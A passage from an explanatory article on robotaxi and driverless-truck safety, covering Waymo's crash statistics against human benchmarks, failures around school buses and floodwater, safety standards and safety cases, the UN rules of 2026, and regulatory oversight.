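The serious-injury figures provide better evidence. About three Waymo crashes killed or seriously injured someone, so at most about three were fatal, apart from any whose severity is still unknown. Waymo's death rate could match the national rate only if nearly all of its serious crashes had been fatal. So deaths are probably rarer with Waymo than with human drivers, but nobody has shown this by counting deaths.

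Showing directly that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers may not take billions of miles. RAND's estimate of 11 billion miles applies to a fleet 20% safer than human drivers. If Waymo's death rate is really 80% lower than the human rate, it would have an 87% chance of demonstrating a lower rate after about 580 million miles. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would reach that distance around the start of 2028.

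### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Those are fair reasons to use the average driver when deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries, but the comparison doesn't show whether a careful driver would be safer switching to one.

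Empty cars complicate the comparison with human drivers. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but a robotaxi often drives empty between passengers. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Among crashes serious enough for comparison, someone was hurt in 44% of driverless crashes with passengers and 14% of those without. For human-driven cars, the figure was 66%. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven cars.

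Waymo points out that it counts injuries outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good reply, because its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. As a rough adjustment, if every crash had been as likely to injure someone as crashes with passengers aboard, Waymo's injury rate would rise by about 56%, to 1.04 per million miles, which is still 72% below the benchmark.

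Another objection, which Quartz reported in July 2026, is that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Matching the benchmark to the same areas answers much of this objection. It can't adjust for higher crash rates late at night, because the public mileage figures are annual averages. None of the cities has much snow, so the record doesn't show how the cars handle winter driving.

Quartz also reported that critics want more independent evaluations. Waymo publishes its mileage and the identification number of every crash, so anyone can repeat the calculation. But the mileage comes only from Waymo, and operators write the crash descriptions. The damage in 26 crashes showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but Jang's language model, given the operators' accounts, identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Waymo's injury and airbag-deployment rates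 rely mostly on separate entries in the report form, so slanted wording affects them less.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car from its crash count. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the comparison is consistent. But neither includes a robotaxi or human driver that stops for no reason and makes two other cars collide.

Some critics expect robotaxis to increase traffic, which could cancel their safety benefit. With an injury rate 18% that of human drivers, robotaxis would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries increased. Waymo's own estimate, that total driving would have to rise by more than 80%, is therefore too low.

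### What other fleets publish

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems but not miles driven. Carrier Management (2026) reports how many crashes from 2021 to 2024 IIHS judged serious enough for a police report, including those with a supervising driver. Waymo had 89, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and all other companies together 10. Only Waymo had published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, so the counts don't show whether, for example, Zoox's ten crashes happened over 10 million miles, which would be a good record, or over 1 million, which would be a bad one.

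Tesla publishes collision rates for its supervised system, in which a person behind the wheel can prevent a crash. Those rates measure the driver and the software together, so they can't be compared with rider-only rates. In 2025, Tesla withheld the descriptions in its robotaxi crash reports as confidential, so outsiders couldn't judge what had happened.

The American reporting rules don't cover fleets in China. Baidu, which runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go, regularly announces how many rides it has provided. The number of rides shows how large the service is, but a safety comparison needs a complete list of crashes, the miles driven and a benchmark for the same streets.

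Jang's method partly avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The comparison can't show whether a company's vehicles crash more or less often overall. It also provides little evidence about Waymo's competitors, since Waymo accounted for 455 of the 456 crashes that met the strictest definition of driverless.

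A list of crashes can still reveal bad driving without a mileage figure. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* describes a federal investigation into Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber. Avride's cars had 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas between December 2025 and May 2026, all with a person monitoring the system. On video, investigators saw cars change lanes into other vehicles and hit stationary objects.

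Publishing mileage would help small companies that drive well. The human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet needs only about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it does better.

### Failures that injury rates miss

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles and said it had finished installing the fix in November. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026), the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six more. In one violation, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

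Most of the violations came after Waymo had installed the fix, which is why NHTSA opened its inquiry into the recall in November 2026. Chen says the agency also wants to identify what caused these later violations. One cause may lie outside the driving software, since a car passed a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it, and schools close for much of the summer.

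The injury rate doesn't show whether the cars are safe around school buses. If a car hit a child in one of every 1,000 violations, the chance of no child being hit in 25 violations would be 97.5%. Unlike one driver's lapse, a software fault may also recur in every car in the fleet until an update fixes it.

Flooding exposed a similar gap. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph. According to the Dallas Observer, Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. Later, in May, videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo paused its service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. Most of Waymo's miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and dry miles there are poor evidence of how a car will respond to a flooded street in Texas.

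Closed work zones also cause trouble because they are uncommon and change from day to day. In August 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco drove into a construction area and got stuck in wet concrete. Nobody was hurt, so the event did not affect any injury rate.

Crash data does not include some kinds of harm. The Dallas Observer describes a video of a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. If the delay made someone's injuries worse, that harm would not appear in any crash report.

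Companies could measure many of these failures by counting encounters instead of miles. For school buses, they could measure the share of stopped buses that their cars pass illegally. If a fleet stopped correctly for 3,000 buses in a row, the company could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000.

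## Standards, safety cases and the decision to deploy

Self-driving cars build up a crash record only once they are driving themselves, so a company has to use other evidence to decide whether to remove the human driver. It usually organises that evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Four standards guide the engineering behind the safety case.

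### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily a driver could keep control. Together, the ratings give an integrity level from A to D. Losing the steering at motorway speed is typically level D, where the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. A driverless car has no driver to keep control, so a hazard that most drivers would handle easily can move up by two levels.

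ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed. For example, the Uber car in Tempe delayed braking for a second because its engineers had programmed it to. Under this standard, engineers remove or avoid known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. It is hard to tell when the search is finished, but one useful sign is how often test drives still produce surprises, such as the conflicts missing from Waymo's scenario library.

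ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the other two ISO standards to machine learning. It covers the data used to train and test a network, and checks on the network once it is in service.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers the whole safety case. It lists topics that the safety case has to address and lets the company choose its methods. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for levels 3 to 5, and that UL 4600 helps close the gap because it also covers infrastructure and company processes.

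| Standard | What could go wrong with a pedestrian behind a parked car |
| --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | The main computer freezes just as she steps out |
| ISO 21448 | Every part works, but the software takes her for part of the parked car |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The training images included too few half-hidden people |
| UL 4600 | The tests were sound, but nobody checked that the cars in service match the cars tested |

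A company can follow all four and still not know whether its car is ready, because none of them sets an acceptable crash rate.

### A safety case for one claim

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) lists the evidence that a safety case for a low-speed automated vehicle should contain. This evidence covers the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the company's safety management. The safety case also needs an argument for why the evidence is enough. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) suggests starting from a claim about avoiding harm to people and breaking it into smaller claims.

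No car could satisfy the claim that it avoids pedestrians who emerge from behind parked cars, since someone can always step out a metre in front of it. Engineers have to narrow the claim, for example by specifying that on a dry street, the car stops in time for any pedestrian who comes into view at least 10 m ahead.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car passes parked cars at no more than 30 km/h | Speed logs from test drives | The software doesn't treat a queue of stopped traffic as parked cars |
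| It brakes within 0.47 s of the pedestrian coming into view | Track tests with dummies | It detects children later than adults |
| The brakes achieve 8 m/s² | Brake tests and a check at every start | Wet leaves on a dry road |
| A backup brakes if the main computer fails | Tests in which engineers switch the computer off | Both computers share a power supply |

At 30 km/h, the car travels 3.9 m in 0.47 s and needs another 4.3 m to brake. It therefore stops after about 8.3 m, and the main claim follows from the subclaims.

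A defeater is a reason why the claim could be wrong even if the evidence is right. For example, the track tests might have used only adult dummies. An adult's head shows above the bonnet of a parked car before she steps out, so the software can detect her earlier, but a small child stays hidden. If the car detects children 0.3 s later than adults, it needs 10.8 m to stop and hits a child 10 m ahead at about 13 km/h.

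The engineers could repeat the tests with child dummies. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a late detection would give them 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of detections are late. Alternatively, they could lower the speed in the first subclaim to 28 km/h. At that speed, the car stops within 10 m even with the extra delay.

The 10 m distance is harder to defend. In the Santa Monica collision, the girl probably came into view about 7 m ahead, judging by the speeds Waymo reported and a delay of 0.47 s. The car could therefore still hit her even if every claim in this safety case were true. To be able to stop within 7 m, the car could travel no faster than about 26 km/h, and to stop within 4 m, no faster than 18 km/h. Testing can't settle which distance to choose, because the choice depends on how much risk people will accept for a faster trip.

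### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two regulations on automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26, which share a technical basis but belong to different treaties. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN regulations bind the countries that apply them, such as Japan and EU members, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. A GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether and how to put it into law.

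The rules cover automated driving systems from level 3 up. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and the law firms that followed the drafting describe five main duties for manufacturers:

- **Safety management:** The company needs an audited system for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the product.
- **Credible tests:** It has to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that its simulator is realistic enough to rely on.
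- **Safety case:** It has to show through claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Data recording:** Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for later inspection.
- **Reporting in service:** The company must monitor its vehicles on the road and report significant safety events.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that, under the draft GTR, authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests before they accept a claim.

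UN Regulation 157 contains a braking calculation that anyone can repeat. By contrast, according to the session minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is reasonable for a system that has to cope with whole cities, because a company could tune its software to any fixed list of tests. But approval then depends on how well the authority can judge the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe. Since countries recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer that convinces one lenient authority could sell the car in many markets.

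Guidance meant to make authorities apply Regulation 185 consistently may arrive after the regulation enters into force. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027, so the "roughly one month" that UN News gave in June was wrong. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance.

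Some questions remain for the next phase of work. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Japanese proposal to consider special requirements for end-to-end networks. Investigators may be unable to reproduce or explain these networks' decisions after a crash. Britain has asked how a car should behave when it can't get the remote support it expects, as happened to many Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut.

### Approval, self-certification and recalls

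In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall if the vehicles turn out to be defective. None of the federal standards covers how well an automated system drives.

| | Before the cars drive | Afterwards | Position in late 2026 |
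| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | An authority approves the type | Manufacturers report data from the road | Has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle; some states also require permits | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | NHTSA is revising voluntary guidance |
| Great Britain | Type approval, then a separate test of whether the car drives safely and legally | A regulator with powers to demand data and impose sanctions | Pilots and permits now, full system from late 2027 |
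| China | Vehicles must meet a mandatory national standard | Government-supervised recalls | Applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* already contains much of what the UN has now adopted. Its recitals call for a safety management system, traffic scenarios for judging the design, criteria for validating simulators, and reports from cars in use. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to adopt the UN regulation as well.

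NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that countries in the 1998 treaty are expected to start the process of adopting all or part of a new GTR, or to give written notice that they can't. The agency is collecting comments on its voluntary guidance until at least 31 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash. NHTSA has also asked to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years, in a form that requires less work from companies.

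Self-certification lets a company launch and correct its software quickly, and it is partly why the United States has so much driverless mileage to study. The disadvantage is that people on public roads are the first to encounter the faults. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after a recall meant to prevent it. Prior approval might not have caught that fault, but a regulator could have asked beforehand how the company tested for school buses and made approval depend on the answer.

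Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines both kinds of control. Jones Day expects it to be fully in force from late 2027 (*Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, 2026). In the meantime, a pilot scheme allows cars on public roads without a safety driver (Gardner, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). Regulations for driverless passenger services went to Parliament in April (Lightwood, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026). After consulting, the government widened the range of information that operators can share with emergency services, so that crews know how to deal with a driverless vehicle at an incident.

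China's delegate told the UN forum that China's rule builds on the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions. Detailed provisions are easier to enforce evenly, but they can become outdated sooner.

### How Waymo approves a release

Regulators usually see the result of a company's decision to deploy, but *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo makes that decision. The company applies twelve criteria before it releases major software, introduces a new vehicle or expands to a new city.

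Six of the twelve criteria concern how the car drives. Engineers compare the car with a reference driver in simulated conflicts and predict its collision rate per million miles. They also check its behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, its compliance with traffic law, its handling of situations that could cause severe injuries, and how often it stops or gets stranded where it shouldn't. The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software bugs, unresolved risks and monitoring on the road.

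The decision passes through three levels of the company:

1. Each method has an owner, who proposes a target before the review and then reports how the new release performed against it.
2. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff weighs the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
3. A safety board, which has already approved the targets, decides whether to release the software and under what limits.

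The limits on a deployment matter as much as the decision to approve it. The board can exclude dense fog from the operating conditions, release the software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, and allow fewer miles in cities where the car has less experience. Capping mileage limits expected harm, which is the crash rate times the distance driven. If engineers can't rule out a rate of 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number at that rate to 0.1.

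A staged release also limits harm, but it makes a fault harder to detect from crashes. An update that tripled the injury-crash rate would add about five crashes a week across Waymo's whole fleet. The same update on 5% of the fleet would add about one every four weeks, too few to distinguish from chance. The monitoring team therefore has to track events that happen more often than crashes, such as hard braking and near misses.

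No single criterion automatically blocks a release. Favarò and colleagues say the company looks at all twelve together, although one event has been enough to stop a deployment in the past. Judgment is unavoidable because some of the measures are new and nobody knows how to add cybersecurity risk to pedestrian risk. But judgment also lets a committee excuse a poor result in one area because of good results elsewhere, at a time when the company wants to launch.

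The paper leaves out the targets. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to determine readiness, and Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks later. Without the targets, outsiders can't tell why software that drove past stopped school buses was approved. One of the twelve criteria compares the car's predicted compliance with traffic rules against a target, so either the target was too loose or the prediction was wrong.

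Once the cars are on the road, a field safety team can suspend all or part of the service. In May 2026, for example, Waymo paused service in six cities because of flooding.

### Removing the driver from a truck

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, said that it wouldn't start driverless operations until its safety case was closed, meaning that evidence supported every claim. At the end of October 2024, it put its progress at 97%. That percentage measures progress through the paperwork more than risk, because the last 3% may contain the hardest claims. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the company closed the case before its launch in spring 2025.

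A few weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the front seat. PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora stressed in *Updating our driverless operations* that the observer wouldn't drive, and that its system had shown it could operate safely over more than 6,000 driverless miles. Even driving that far without a crash only rules out crash rates above one in 2,000 miles, so the evidence of safety had to come almost entirely from the safety case. PACCAR's request shows that a business partner can impose a condition that neither the developer nor a regulator considered necessary.

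### What insurers, customers and passengers want

An insurer has to know how often a fleet will produce claims and who will pay for them. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash that a self-driving car causes and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer therefore needs recorded data showing whether the system was driving. The fact that a fleet is insured is weak evidence that it is safe, because an insurer can cover a mediocre fleet by charging more.

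A truck that pulls onto the shoulder whenever it rains may be safe, but freight companies are unlikely to pay for such an unreliable service. Developers therefore have a commercial incentive to widen the conditions in which their trucks are allowed to drive, which is one reason to have someone outside the sales department approve the change.

Passengers and the public think about safety less statistically. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) summarises six workshops that the British government held on the subject. Participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a sensible speed, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The document also cites research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that many people didn't treat safety as a priority, but that a standard above that of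 careful human drivers could significantly increase support.

### How safe is safe enough?

The Law Commissions offered three possible safety standards for British law on self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but were otherwise divided. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it.

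The argument for deploying self-driving cars once they are safer than the average driver is that waiting longer would lead to more deaths. A 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled introducing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver, and found that this would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting until they were almost perfect. The argument assumes that the cars keep improving and that the public keeps accepting them. Cruise lost its driverless permit within weeks of one serious crash, so continued public acceptance is doubtful for a company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers.

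Supporters of the careful-driver standard reply that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that nobody would hire a chauffeur who drove only that well. Their standard is also practical, because an examiner can test for it before launch. Some critics consider it unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. Industry respondents answered that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard.

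A third view concerns who bears the risk. In this invented example, robotaxis replace human drivers in a city:

| Seriously injured each year | With human drivers | With robotaxis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in cars | 70 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 15 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

If robotaxis halved total injuries but injured 50% more cyclists, a standard based on the total would approve them, even though cyclists would gain nothing from the passengers' greater safety. Britain's draft principles would count against the robotaxis, because the principles call for avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Waymo's record doesn't show this conflict between people in cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but it doesn't show whether smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or children getting off a school bus, face more risk.

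Engineers tend to use a fourth phrase, the absence of unreasonable risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls avoiding such risk central to both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, industry standards base acceptable risk on society's moral concepts. The phrase is broad enough to cover average injury rates, rare disasters and fairness between groups. Its weakness is that, without an agreed benchmark, the developer usually decides what society accepts.

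The British government proposes applying the careful-driver standard through ten principles about behaviour. It rejected a numerical target because small pilots won't produce enough data and crash figures arrive too late for the decision. Both reasons are sound, but the government also assumes that cars which behave carefully when assessed will be safe as a fleet. Judging by careful behaviour works fairly well for human learners, who share the examiner's common sense, but a machine can drive well for an hour and still mishandle a flooded road. The standards are therefore best used in sequence, with tests of careful behaviour before launch and then, as the miles accumulate, comparisons of injuries with the human average, made separately for each group.

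### Who checks the safety case?

Safety cases are open to bias because the developer writes them. It chooses the claims, tests and targets, and its staff naturally look for evidence that the car is safe. The manufacturer of the British Nimrod patrol aircraft missed a fire hazard in its safety case, which it completed with another company acting as independent adviser. Soon afterwards, in 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that careful work would have revealed the hazard. Too many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

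Waymo tries to reduce this bias by having separate teams write the safety case and run the tests, and another internal reviewer check the result, but all of them work for Waymo. Torc, another driverless truck developer, says on its website that it uses an outside assessor. Aurora hired the safety company Edge Case to audit its safety case in early 2026 and called the result independent validation in an announcement carried by Business Wire. An outside auditor can find gaps that insiders miss, but Aurora chose the auditor, paid for the work and announced the outcome.

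Methods for auditing safety cases are also immature. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) argues that engineers have put far more effort into building safety cases than into ways of evaluating them. The industry consortium AVSC (2025) has published advice on judging whether evidence supports each claim, and *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) covers the same problem.

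Monitoring answers the objection better, because a safety case includes predictions that can turn out wrong. If a company predicts 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and its cars have 2, some part of the argument was false, however persuasive it seemed. Favarò and colleagues describe this comparison as part of Waymo's process. The comparison would be more convincing to outsiders if companies gave their predictions to a regulator before launch, because nobody could adjust them afterwards.

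### Human oversight before and after the event

Nobody can approve an emergency stop in the 0.93 s available. People oversee such decisions by setting limits beforehand, suspending the fleet when something goes wrong, and reviewing what happened.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but most of its duties don't apply directly to vehicles, which remain under type-approval law. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. This is sensible as long as oversight means control over where and how the cars operate. A rule that a person must be able to intervene in every decision would be impossible to meet when the decision is most urgent.

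Suspending a fleet takes minutes or hours, but it can still prevent most of the harm from a bad update. Waymo's cars together drive about 23,000 miles every hour. The fleet would cover about 140,000 miles if staff needed six hours to notice a fault and withdraw the software, and almost 12 million if they needed three weeks. Operators also need to plan how to stop the fleet, because cars that all halt where they are can block ambulances.

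Companies need early signs of trouble to act this quickly. The European Commission tested some possible signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. But normal driving is so much more common than crashes that nearly every alarm based on either measure alone would be false. Staff would still have to examine the flagged events and look for a pattern.

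Review also depends on regulators receiving the facts, and California accused Cruise of failing to disclose them after the San Francisco collision. The data recorder required by the UN rules preserves what the car did, but a regulator can act on that record within days only if the company hands over the complete recording and points out the relevant part.
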